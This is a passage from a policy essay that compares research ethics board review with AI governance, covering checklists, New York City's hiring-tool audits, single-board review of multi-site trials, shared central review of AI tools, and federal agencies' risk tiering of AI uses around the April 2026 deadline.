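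A member who says nothing about a question at a meeting may have read the protocol beforehand and been satisfied, so silence doesn't prove that nobody thought about it. Lidz said in Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* that the discussions were thoughtful and serious, and that boards often took a study's benefit for granted. The boards did pay attention to risk, bringing up ways to minimise it in 65 of the 82 reviews where the application had left a gap.

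Many of the changes boards make to consent forms seem to do little for safety. Dolly Katz was an investigator on a tuberculosis study that needed approval from 36 boards, and she also served on the CDC's own board. She said in *IRBs tie up study with informed consent changes* (2009) that most of the changes the boards requested seemed to be more about protecting the institution. The German and Austrian boards that Kästner and colleagues studied commented on readability and grammar far more often than on risk.

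Rewriting forms can also introduce errors. The NSABP, a group that runs cancer trials, compared the consent forms its hospitals used with the templates it had approved. In one review, 10% of the forms had serious anomalies that could affect patients' understanding of the trial, according to Relias Media's *QA program checks consent form accuracy*. When a form misstated the risks or benefits, the group had patients repeat the consent process. Local boards had caused some of the discrepancies by adding standard paragraphs, and hospital staff had caused others by editing the forms.

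The federal crackdown probably gave boards another reason to concentrate on documents, but it can't have been the only one. In the survey of 61 American institutions in 1974–75, more than 20 years before the crackdown, most of the changes boards requested already concerned consent, so we can't assume that boards used to pay more attention to harm. German and Austrian boards had no American inspectors to worry about. A more ordinary explanation for the focus on documents is that any member can improve a sentence in a consent form, but few can judge whether a new drug is too dangerous.

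### When a checklist helps

To close the gaps, Lidz proposed that the chair keep a checklist of the criteria and make sure the board had settled each one before moving on. Staff could handle some routine matters, such as checking whether an application contained the necessary privacy protections, leaving the board more time to consider risk.

A checklist would help with failures that people already know about and can easily check. *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* found that the boards that reviewed the trial of ventilator settings approved consent forms that differed in how many of the basic required elements they included. A checklist would have caught those omissions. It would also catch overdue yearly re-reviews, which accounted for about half of the federal citations about re-review between 1998 and 2002.

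Checklists are especially useful to new reviewers. When Babb joined Boston College's board, members had to remember eight standard elements of consent, along with two kinds of waiver, each with its own conditions. Babb felt anxious and hoped others would remember them. A newcomer trying to recall all the requirements has less attention left for whether the study is dangerous.

A standard list also makes decisions much easier to compare than if each board writes whatever it likes. If every board has to record how likely it thinks a serious injury is, someone can find out which boards are unusually relaxed about that risk.

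A checklist works much less well for trade-offs. "Has the board compared the risks with the benefits?" is a good reminder, but a tired board can quickly answer yes. Suppose a drug might prevent one stroke for every hundred patients and leave ten of them too tired to work. The members have to decide how much those outcomes matter, and a ticked box doesn't show whether they did. A checklist also can't include a harm that nobody has thought of yet, which is a bigger problem for AI systems that can do things their predecessors couldn't.

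Lidz's suggestion helps only if boards use the time they save on forms for more useful work. American boards did hand routine work to staff, which in principle gave members more time to discuss risk. But in the recordings, made after much of that change, the boards still often failed to compare risks with benefits.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, is one of the best-studied examples of compulsory paperwork for AI. Employers must have a tool audited for bias every year and tell applicants that they use it, but nobody has to approve the tool. An employer can publish very poor audit results and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although discrimination laws still apply.

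Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. For tools that score people rather than select them, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

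For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find between July 2023 and November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8.

Some employers may have broken the law by not publishing an audit. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. This doesn't prove widespread non-compliance, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test, so outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. An earlier study called this "null compliance".

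Other employers complied with the law but learned little about their tools. The law allows auditors to use test data when there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports used test data. In some cases, the auditors had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will tend to be similar for men and women, even if the real tool's scores are not. Employers can also use data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, even if their own applicants are very different.

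Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose that in the example above, another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 40 of 150 women, and the impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.53. If they were all women and it selected them all, the ratio rises to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for each group and found that the true value of 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. This assumption is extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

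A better checklist would have fixed some of these problems. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used the tool, but the researchers couldn't find that date in 86% of the audits. More than half of the audits had an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor compared each group with the most selected group. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a standard format and a central public collection of audits, which would make both kinds of mistake easy to spot.

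State auditors found far more potential problems than New York City had found at the same companies. They attributed the difference partly to the city's failure to follow its own enforcement workbook or consult its technology office, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Complaints weren't a reliable backup, because 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. The department has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The interviews and demonstrations could reveal things that a published summary leaves out.

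New York's hiring law never required anyone to judge whether a tool was acceptable, so it isn't an example of judgment turning into a checklist. The law has produced some useful information, but it leaves employers to decide what to do about it.

The city also keeps a list of the AI its agencies use. In 2026, another state audit noted that the city relied on agencies to report their own tools (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026). A spokesman responded that the latest list had a record number of tools. A longer list helps if it means agencies are leaving less out, but it doesn't mean anyone has examined the tools.

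### One question, answered two ways

Suppose a retailer wants to use software that scores job applications, and its internal review form includes the question "Have you tested the tool for bias?" The team answers, "Yes. An independent auditor found an impact ratio of 0.92 for women."

The answer could be true. The auditor might have looked at 1,000 of the retailer's applicants, half men and half women, and found that 260 of the men and 240 of the women scored above the median. Those rates are 52% and 48%, and 48 ÷ 52 is about 0.92, well above 0.8.

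But the retailer plans to interview only the 100 applicants with the highest scores, and 65 of those are men. At that cutoff the tool selects 13% of the men and 7% of the women, so the impact ratio is 0.54. The audit used the measure that New York's law prescribes, but it missed the problem because that measure is based on the median score, which isn't the retailer's cutoff.

A reviewer can find out in a few minutes how the retailer will use the scores, but deciding what to do takes longer. If the software deducts points for gaps in employment, it may be penalising women who took time off to look after children. The reviewer could require the team to remove that factor and test the software again before using it. If more of the men had a licence that the job really requires, the decision would be harder, and the reviewer might ask whether the retailer could train people after hiring them.

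Once someone has discovered the problem with the cutoff, the form can include the question "What is the impact ratio at the score you will actually use?" so that later reviewers don't have to rediscover the problem. The form improves in this way only if somebody still looks at cases closely enough to find problems it doesn't cover.

When software sets a product's requirements based on employees' answers, as at Microsoft, a team with a deadline has a reason to answer dishonestly if that means less work. Someone therefore needs to check a sample of the answers against the product.

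Similar questions apply to the safety reports that developers publish with frontier models. "We tested whether the model helps people make biological weapons" is a formal answer. To judge whether the test could have affected the release, a reader needs to know what result would have stopped the release, whether the developer set that threshold before seeing the results, and whether it tested the version it released. When a report credits an outside institute with finding vulnerabilities, the reader also needs to know whether the developer fixed them before launch.

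## What happened when many boards were replaced by one?

In the United States, hospitals that handed their ethics review to a single outside board usually got approval sooner, though the evidence for this comes from weak comparisons. New work coordinating between institutions offset some of the work saved. Nobody seems to have measured whether the change affected participants' safety.

### How one board reviews a study at 40 hospitals

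Suppose researchers want to test a vaccine at 40 American hospitals. Under single-board review, one board becomes the board of record, and its decision counts for all 40. The other hospitals keep their boards for other work, but each signs a reliance agreement to accept the outside review.

The agreement also divides duties between the board of record and each hospital. The board compares the risks with the benefits, approves the consent form, re-reviews the study and reports serious problems to federal regulators. Each hospital still supervises its own researchers, follows state law and obtains its other internal approvals, such as radiation safety. Hospitals often cite legal liability as a reason not to give up their own review. The Institute for Progress replies that lawsuits over research nearly always concern how a hospital carried out a study, which remains the hospital's responsibility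 whichever board reviews it.

A distant board can't know everything about 40 hospitals, so each hospital fills in a local context form. Hospitals might report that state law sets an unusually high age for consenting as an adult, or that they don't compensate people injured in research. The board can then approve one consent form with a few paragraphs specific to each hospital.

Negotiating dozens of separate contracts could easily take longer than the reviews they replace. SMART IRB, a platform launched in 2016 with NIH money, offers a master agreement that institutions sign once and reuse. The agreement can be used for any study eligible for reliance, whoever pays for the research, according to Causey (2022), in *Single IRB Approach Can Deliver More Efficient Clinical Trials*.

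How much expert time this saves depends on whether the hospitals stop reviewing. If 40 boards each spend five hours on the vaccine study, the total is 200 hours. A single board could spend 15 hours on it, and each hospital two hours on forms and coordination, for a total of 95. But if half the hospitals also repeat the five-hour review, the total rises to 195.

### From a cancer board to a federal rule

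By 2010 the National Cancer Institute, which is part of NIH, was running a national central board for cancer trials. The FDA had encouraged central review in its 2006 guidance, but many hospitals still preferred their own boards.

The early case for central review was mostly about time and money. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* describes a different argument, which Jerry Menikoff made in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2010. When many boards review the same study, each may feel less responsible for it, which could expose participants to undue risks. The German and Austrian boards described earlier may be an example, since some of them accepted another board's decision without reviewing the study themselves.

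NIH published a draft policy in December 2014 that would require single-board review of the multi-site studies it funded in the United States. The final version came out in June 2016 and took effect on January 25, 2018. It has limited exceptions, such as when the law requires local review.

The revised Common Rule extended the single-board requirement to most other federally supported research from January 20, 2020. The federal agency supporting a study has the final say on which board reviews it. After universities objected to switching studies already under way, the health department let many older ones keep multiple boards, according to AAMC's *NIH Policy Single IRB*.

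That left privately funded trials of drugs and medical devices, where each hospital can still insist on its own review. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed requiring a single board for these trials too, with some exceptions. Hurley's *FDA Proposes New Rule on Cooperative Research to Harmonize with Common Rule* explains that the rule would take effect a year after the agency published the final version.

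The final version has been slow to appear. WCG, a company that runs independent boards, once told customers to expect it in December 2024. A later version of the same page, *Demystifying FDA Processes*, gives January 2026. In June 2026, HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the health department's plan for speeding up clinical trials, said only that the FDA "is considering rulemaking". BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) noted that formal rulemaking can take more than a year.

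*The Foundation's Role in Advancing Medical Product Development in the United States*, an August 2026 document from the Reagan-Udall Foundation, seems to contradict this because it lists a "Single IRB Rule" under final actions and guidance. That entry may refer to the government's published agenda of planned rules, which the document also mentions. No final rule appears to have been published, so private sponsors can use a single board but can't yet make every hospital accept it.

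### Did approval get faster?

The best-known American comparison comes from INVESTED, a trial of two flu vaccines in people with serious heart disease. *Preparing for a Pragmatic Influenza Vaccine Clinical Trial* (Rethinking Clinical Trials, 2016) reports that the University of Wisconsin–Madison acted as the board of record under a master agreement written for the trial. Sites that ceded their review got approval in an average of 81 days, a third less than the 121 days for sites that did not.

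The 121 days came from the only site that did not cede review. The other thirteen did, so the comparison can't separate the effect of ceding from whatever else was unusual about that hospital. The trial had 39 sites by February 2017, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *INVESTED Vanguard Year* (2017), so the 14 in the comparison were a minority. The sites reported their own times and costs, and the researchers had to estimate the cost of ordinary review because nobody had recorded it.

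The sites that ceded review also reported higher initial costs and more administrative work, partly because the process was new to them. Some signed the agreement but still carried out parts of their own review. They may have distrusted the other board, or their offices may simply have kept following their existing procedures.

*Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance* covers more sites. In nine large trials of heart treatments between 2004 and 2012, sites with a central board took a median of 199 days from receiving the protocol to enrolling their first patient, compared with 287 days for sites with a local board. That time included contracts, training and recruitment as well as ethics review.

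An 88-day difference is large, but the researchers didn't separate academic hospitals from other sites. If private clinics were more likely to use central boards and also signed contracts faster, they would have started sooner whichever type of board they used.

The first use of a reliance agreement can be very slow. In the case study *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials*, the first hospital took 11 months to get approval under such an agreement, while later hospitals averaged about a month. A single-board system could therefore look like a failure in its first year and a success in its third, even if the rules stayed the same. Institutions that work together repeatedly would get most of the benefit.

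European data show what can happen when central review doesn't replace local review. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* followed an observational study of brain injuries through several national systems. Centres that needed only their own board's approval waited a median of 50 days, and those that needed a central approval waited 138. But "central" covered three very different arrangements:

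| Approval needed before the study could start | Centres with data | Median days |
|---|---|---|
| Local board only | 10 | 50 |
| One central approval for the whole country | 16 | 98 |
| Central approval, followed by extensive local review at other centres | 17 | 189 |
| Central approval, followed by another type of approval at other centres | 15 | 104 |

Centres with both a central review and an extensive local one took almost twice as long as those with a single national approval. This fits what happened in the United States, where hospitals added a central review without giving up their own. The countries also differed in staffing, law and much else, so we can't tell from the table how much of the delay came from the double review.

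The local boards were the fastest, which weakens the argument that central review is better because it's quick. But each local board approved the study for one centre, while a national approval allowed every centre in the country to start. A slower central review could therefore still use much less expert time in total. The fastest approvals, in Serbia and Romania, took a single day, so some of the speed may have come from boards reading less.

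### What the UK's single opinion leaves unsolved

In the UK, one research ethics committee gives one opinion for all the sites in a study. Hospitals then decide whether they have the staff and facilities to take part, without repeating the ethics review. The American reforms aim for roughly the same arrangement, which the UK achieved through a national service rather than thousands of contracts.

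Replacing many boards with one doesn't guarantee speed. The slowest centre in the European brain-injury study was in the UK and waited 535 days, although one extreme case can't show how the system usually performs.

A single opinion also hides disagreement between reviewers but does not remove it. Twelve UK committees split nine to three on the trial in premature babies, but an ordinary applicant would have heard from only one of them. Every hospital in a study gets the same decision, which looks consistent, but a similar study sent to a different committee could get the opposite one.

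Under the old American system, researchers could see how inconsistent boards were by comparing the letters from 40 of them. Once a single board reviews each study, someone has to send a sample of cases to a second board to find out how often the two would disagree.

### The objections of 2015, and what happened next

SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting research participants, opposed NIH's draft policy in April 2015. In *Attachment F*, it supported voluntary use of single boards but called a mandate "premature". It wanted NIH to fund research on the idea first and to reward institutions that chose to try it.

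Its first complaint was that NIH had little evidence. The draft supported its claim that single boards were more cost-effective with only one paper, a 2010 evaluation of the National Cancer Institute's central board. That board was a permanent national one, created for central review. Under the new policy, many reviews would go to university boards that had little experience of reviewing for other institutions and whose software wasn't designed for it.

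NIH went ahead with the policy anyway, and later paid for advice on how to evaluate it. The advice came from CTTI, a partnership that works to improve clinical trials, in its *Evaluation Framework for the NIH Single IRB Policy* (2019). CTTI interviewed research administrators and studied two universities that had each reviewed research for other institutions and relied on other institutions' reviews. It concluded that a definitive evaluation of the policy's effects was not feasible.

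There was no baseline, and many institutions had started using single boards before the deadline, some to prepare for it and some because sponsors wanted them to. Institutions defined and timed the steps of a review differently. Experts didn't agree on how to measure the quality of a review, and NIH didn't have a complete list of the review boards. Some of these problems would have been much easier to solve in 2015, when the advisory committee asked for data.

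CTTI recommended an annual survey with standard definitions, which could help institutions improve but wouldn't show whether the policy had worked. NIH doesn't appear to have published a full evaluation since then.

NIH could have tested the policy better by introducing the requirement for a randomly chosen half of its new multi-site studies and waiting two years before extending it to the rest. Both groups would have had similar hospitals and research, so a difference in approval times would probably have been due to the policy. NIH could also have learned about safety by asking experts to look for serious problems in the approved protocols without telling them which group each study was in.

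The committee also predicted that institutions would create procedures to cope with the new system, because other internal reviews often depended on the ethics board. For example, a radiation safety committee might require a sentence in the consent form, or a researcher's financial conflict of interest might mean someone else had to run the study. If the ethics review moved to another state, somebody would have to pass these decisions back and forth.

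That prediction has held up fairly well, judging by INVESTED and the Institute for Progress, a think tank that complains of "local context creep". Hospitals use the local context form to ask for extra conditions or to reopen ethical questions that the board of record has already settled. The institute wants a standard federal form limited to facts such as state law and required safety approvals.

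A strict limit would save time, but it assumes that local facts and ethical judgments are easy to separate. If a hospital mostly treats people who have just arrived in the country, the form can report which languages they speak. But whether they would feel able to refuse if their doctor invited them to join a trial is partly a fact about the hospital and partly a judgment about consent.

SACHRP also doubted that ethics review caused much of the delay. The study of 14 hospitals supports this, since board review took about 16% of the total time. So does the health department's 2026 plan, which names budget and contract negotiations as key barriers to starting trials. If contracts take six months and the ethics review runs alongside them for three, cutting the review to one month won't bring the start date forward.

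Some of the committee's worries have eased. It doubted that institutions could agree on template contracts without more guidance, and SMART IRB now provides a template. The committee also described how the National Cancer Institute's central board had delayed reviews by repeatedly asking researchers to reformat documents, fix hyperlinks and change margins. Central boards can therefore become preoccupied with paperwork just as local ones do, and a hospital that relies on a central board has little power to change how it works.

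### Boards that charge for reviews

Independent boards are companies or non-profits that belong to no hospital or university and charge a fee for each review. They reviewed 25% of research on experimental drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, according to the Institute for Progress. Drug companies often use them even for trials at universities that have their own boards.

One attraction of a large independent board is that it might review hundreds of complicated trials of a type that a university board sees once a year, and so learn where the problems usually are. Separation from the hospital could also reduce conflicts of interest. In the gene therapy trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died, the lead researcher had a financial interest in a company that stood to benefit. The university had granted that company exclusive licences and depended on it for research money. Most members of the bodies overseeing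 the trial worked for the university.

Independent boards are probably faster as well, although the think tank's figures are weak. It compared an independent board's published times with data from one Veterans Affairs hospital collected between 2009 and 2011. It also gave an independent board a description of the rare-disease study that took two and a half years to approve. The board estimated a fee of $1,105 and a wait of about seven days, but this was a quote to a possible customer rather than a report of a completed review.

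The obvious objection is that the sponsor pays the board that reviews its trials. A university board has a similar conflict, since its employer wants the grant money, but a sponsor can switch boards much more easily than a professor can change university. A company that runs 20 trials a year will soon learn which boards ask the fewest questions. The boards will learn this too, so standards can fall without anyone offering a bribe.

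The FDA's proposal could make this worse. The sponsor would select the single board, according to DIA Global Forum's *The FDA sIRB Power Shift and Its Impact on Clinical Research Efficiency*, and a hospital that didn't trust that board could only decline to take part. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access* (2026) still listed how the board would be chosen among the questions for institutions to clarify. The UK largely avoids the problem because a booking system can assign the committee.

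The Institute for Progress argues that independent boards have good reason to review carefully, since failing a federal audit could lose them business. That would be more reassuring if audits were frequent and tested judgment as well as procedure. At least one independent board has approved a fake study in a covert government test. One failure doesn't show that these boards are worse than university boards. The think tank also proposes mandatory accreditation and spot checks aimed at the few large boards that review the most research.

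Who chooses the board seems to matter more than who pays it. Sponsors could pay a fixed fee into a common fund, and a regulator could assign each study to one of several accredited boards with the right expertise. The boards would still specialise, but they wouldn't get more work by being lenient. They would have less reason to be quick, so the regulator would have to set time limits and watch for rushed reviews.

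### When one board's mistake reaches every hospital

Replacing many reviews with one also changes how mistakes spread. Suppose a study at ten hospitals has a serious flaw, and any board that reads the protocol has a 10% chance of missing it. If the boards miss things independently of each other:

| | Ten separate boards | One board for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the flawed study starts somewhere | 65% | 10% |
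| Chance that it starts at all ten hospitals | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Average number of hospitals that start it | 1 | 1 |

On average, the same number of hospitals start the flawed study whether they have separate boards or share one. Separate boards quite often let it through at one or two hospitals. A single board usually stops it everywhere, but occasionally approves it for every hospital.

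The "1 in 10 billion" figure is far too optimistic because real boards tend to overlook the same things, as the 1982 test with deliberately flawed protocols suggested. A subtle statistical error could easily get past ten boards whose members have similar training.

In this example, at least one of ten boards is nearly certain to notice the flaw. That's a big advantage if the other nine find out, but the old American system had no reliable way to tell them. A board wrote to its local researcher, who might fix the problem at one hospital or drop out of the study while the other hospitals carried on.

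A single board also has time to read more carefully. If it takes three times as long over the study as each separate board would have, and this halves its chance of missing the flaw, the average number of affected hospitals falls from one to a half while total review time drops by 70%. If an organisation gives none of the saved time to the central review, it gets faster review but no more careful reading, and a flaw the board misses reaches every site.

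Central review can also make it easier to spot safety problems after a study begins. Suppose one patient at each of six hospitals develops the same rare liver problem. Six local boards may each dismiss it as a coincidence, but a board that receives all six reports can see the pattern. SACHRP accepted this argument even though it opposed the mandate.

The hospitals that rely on the board are the last check on its decisions, since their officials can refuse to host a study it has approved. The Institute for Progress would let them refuse only for practical or legal reasons, such as a lack of staff. A hospital with an ethical objection would have to complain to federal regulators, and the study would pause while the regulators considered the complaint. This would prevent pointless repeat reviews, but it would also discourage hospitals with doubts but no proof from objecting. A compromise would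 be to let hospitals refuse on ethical grounds if they explained why to the board and all the other sites. The other sites could then act on the objection, which they rarely had a chance to do when every board worked alone.

### Reviewing an AI model once and each use locally

AI review could use the same structure. One reviewer would examine the properties of a model or product that stay the same wherever people use it, and each organisation would examine its own use. Hospitals that buy the same tool are a natural place to start, because their AI committees may otherwise each ask the vendor the same questions.

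Suppose 20 hospitals want to buy the sepsis warning system. The algorithm's origin, purpose and validation are the same at every hospital, so one strong technical team could check them more thoroughly than 20 separate committees. The team could also test whether the system works equally well for men and women, and what happens when a blood test result is missing.

Suppose this team finds that the system catches 80% of patients who develop sepsis and gives a false alarm for 10% of those who don't. Whether that's good enough depends on how common sepsis is among the patients each hospital monitors:

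| Per 1,000 patients monitored | Hospital where 10% develop sepsis | Hospital where 2% develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Cases caught | 80 | 16 |
| Cases missed | 20 | 4 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 47% | 14% |

At the first hospital, about half the alarms are real. At the second, nurses get six false alarms for every real one and may well start to ignore them. The central team didn't make a mistake, and no amount of extra testing on its part would have settled the question for the second hospital. But the local committee can work out in a few minutes what share of its hospital's alarms would be real, if it has the central team's results and knows its own sepsis rate.

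The committee would also have to check who responds to an alarm at three in the morning, and whether the system performs as well locally as it did in the central test. If nurses at one hospital record vital signs every hour and nurses at another every four hours, the system has less data at the second. A short trial, with the alarms recorded but hidden from staff, would show whether the 80% figure also holds locally.

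Ethics boards' experience suggests that hospitals might formally accept the central review and then repeat it, especially if their lawyers worry about liability. A busy committee could also treat central approval as permission to skip the local check, which seems at least as likely with AI. An agreement between the hospitals and the central reviewer should therefore list both the local and the central questions and make somebody responsible for each.

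A committee also can't sensibly rely on a review it can't read. If the central team publishes only "passed", the second hospital can't work out how many false alarms to expect. The US testing centre's unpublished assessments of frontier models create the same problem. An agency that wants to use one of those models in a benefits office might have to repeat tests the government has already paid for.

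Models also change more easily than drugs do. If the vendor updates the sepsis system in March, an approval from January may no longer apply. The vendor should have to tell the central reviewer before the update, and the reviewer should tell every hospital which results have changed. Hospitals should also report failures to the central reviewer, who could recognise a pattern that no single hospital would see.

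If the vendor chooses and pays this reviewer, it has the same reason as a drug company to prefer a lenient one. Hospitals could instead set up a reviewer together. Four New York medical centres did this for ethics review in 1998, founding an independent board called BRANY because their own boards were often too slow to attract industry trials. A reviewer that belongs to the buyers has less reason to please the vendor, although BRANY's founders also hoped to bring in business.

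Testing whether the division works would be fairly easy. A hospital network could randomly choose half its hospitals to receive a shared technical review of each new tool, while the other half assessed the tools on their own. After a year, it could compare the hours spent, the changes each committee required and the problems that appeared in use. This would avoid INVESTED's problem of comparing 13 sites with one.

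### Could national AI institutes rely on each other?

Government institutes that test frontier models could save even more time, because each evaluation takes so much specialist work. Several have already tested models together and divided the tasks. A reliance agreement would go further, because one institute would accept another's results instead of running its own tests. The American institute would probably save the most time, because it has far less money than the British one.

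The institutes would have to agree on which version of the model to test, which safeguards to switch on or off, and how hard the testers should try to get dangerous help from it. Otherwise, even after signing an agreement, an institute could rely on a test that didn't measure what it needed to know. Some of the evidence is also secret. The American government may not want to share classified test questions about biological weapons, even with an ally, and an ally may not want to depend on results it can't examine.

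National differences would matter less for measurements than for decisions. A model's ability to find a serious flaw in widely used software doesn't vary by country, but the decision to allow its release might, because one country may already have fixed its power grid's software while another hasn't. So institutes could share test results as if they were one board and still leave each government to decide for itself whether to allow the release.

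The British and American institutes would still need some overlap in their testing. If the British institute tested all models for cyber risks and the American one tested all of them for biological risks, a mistake by either would affect both countries. But when developers give testers only a few weeks, repeating every test means leaving other dangers untested. Each institute could wait for the other's first results, then choose a small part of the work to repeat, concentrating on the tests where a wrong answer would do the most damage.

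## Can sorting cases by risk put scrutiny where it is needed?

An organisation that can't examine every case closely can sort them into risk tiers and spend most of its expert time on the dangerous ones. But a risky case wrongly placed in the lowest tier may never reach an expert. No company or agency seems to have published a measured rate of such mistakes for AI. The best recent evidence comes from US government agencies, which had until April 2026 to put safeguards on their high-impact AI uses or end them. Some agencies moved uses to a lower tier instead.

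### Who chooses the tier

A tier system needs a rule, someone to supply the facts and someone to apply the rule. It also needs someone to check the result, because whoever supplies the facts usually wants the lower tier.

The simplest arrangement is self-classification, in which the team that wants to launch a system picks its risk tier. The team knows the system best, and its choice takes no reviewer time. But a higher tier means more work and a later launch for the team. This conflict of interest is presumably why US federal guidance advises institutions not to let investigators decide whether their own studies are exempt from ethics review.

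Trained staff have less to gain from a low tier, and they see enough cases to notice when a description leaves something out. But they cost more and don't always agree. When 43 Veterans Affairs medical centres reviewed the same observational study, together they assigned it to every tier in the American system.

Software can also apply the rule. Products with the same answers then always get the same tier, and teams learn their tier immediately. But software can't detect a false answer unless someone gives it other evidence, and a flaw in the rule affects every product that fits it.

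In the year to June 2026, Microsoft updated its rules for assigning risk levels to generative AI products. An employee answers a few factual questions, and software assigns requirements based on the answers. Some requirements apply to every product of a given type, such as a model or an application. Others apply only in certain scenarios, such as when a product can act as an agent or hold open-ended personal conversations.

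Factual questions are a good choice. "Is this product risky?" invites a team to argue for the answer it wants, whereas a colleague can check the answer to "Can it send a message without a person's approval?" by opening the product. (Both questions are invented.)

Microsoft's three triggers for a Sensitive Uses review, which cover foreseeable harm to people's life opportunities, safety or rights, take more judgment to apply. Computer vision in a public square could qualify, for example, if it made people afraid to protest there. Because the harm must be foreseeable, a team that builds a chatbot for planning homework may answer "no" in good faith if it doesn't foresee that some teenagers will talk to it about self-harm. In 2025 Microsoft started a programme to study new capabilities, such as memory and control of a user's computer, before its formal policies cover them, which should help it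 keep the questions up to date. The company has also added quality checks to the routing, but its account doesn't include how many products those checks moved to another tier, so outsiders can't tell how well the questions work.

### The federal deadline of April 2026

The rules for federal agencies come from an April 2025 memo by the White House Office of Management and Budget, or OMB. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain categories of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, deciding on benefits and screening job applicants. An official can decide that a use in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition, but must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The agency must publish a summary of the reasons,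 and the chief AI officer can reverse the decision at any time.

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use:

1. Test the system before deployment, with realistic outcomes in mind.
2. Complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the system for harm and for changes after deployment.
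4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people affected by its decisions a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document all of this, and had to stop any high-impact use that fell short. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer has certified them. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to fill in the safeguard section of their inventories only for fully deployed high-impact uses. An agency could therefore respond to the deadline by adding safeguards, retiring the use, moving it back to a pilot or to development, or deciding that it wasn't high-impact.

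Agencies did all of these things. Reporters contacted 28 of them for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, and found a wide range of responses:

| Agency | Response around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard section for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use; said it had paused or stopped any use that fell short |
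| NASA | Reported compliance for its one high-impact use, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
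| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | Posted no updated inventory and did not reply to FedScoop |

Veterans Affairs had by far the most to do, but less than its 215 high-impact uses suggest, because only 90 of them were in full use. That is about one every three working days over a year. The inventory also doesn't show how good the work was, because most of the safeguard fields are multiple-choice questions. An agency can answer that it has tested a system, for example, without saying what the test found.

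Homeland Security's delay mattered more than most. The department had 51 active high-impact uses in January, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. One was Mobile Fortify, an app that checks people's faces and fingerprints against government records. Immigration agents had been using it since May 2025, although their agency hadn't finished the impact assessment or set up an appeal process. In July the department posted its update with most of the safeguard sections filled in, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy non-profit, questioned what had happened between April and July. If the safeguards weren't in place by April 3, the department should have switched the systems off.

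An agency can also ask its chief AI officer for a waiver, but FedScoop found hardly any. The Energy Department had waived the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It had also labelled that tool as not high-impact, so the tool apparently didn't need a waiver.

Waivers are probably so rare because the rules give an agency that wanted to avoid the required practices little reason to choose one. To waive even one practice, the chief AI officer has to show in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Deciding that a use isn't high-impact removes all seven practices at once, and the memo doesn't require anyone to recertify that decision.

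### Correction or avoidance?

Agencies use the high-impact label unevenly. It covers 59% of listed AI uses at Veterans Affairs, 36% at the Justice Department and 23% at Homeland Security, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* At Health and Human Services, it covers two of nearly 450. Some variation is reasonable, since Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and many of NASA's uses are research. But it is hard to explain why a health department would have almost no uses that affect health or safety. Four of its uses carried the equivalent label in 2024, and none of them has it now.

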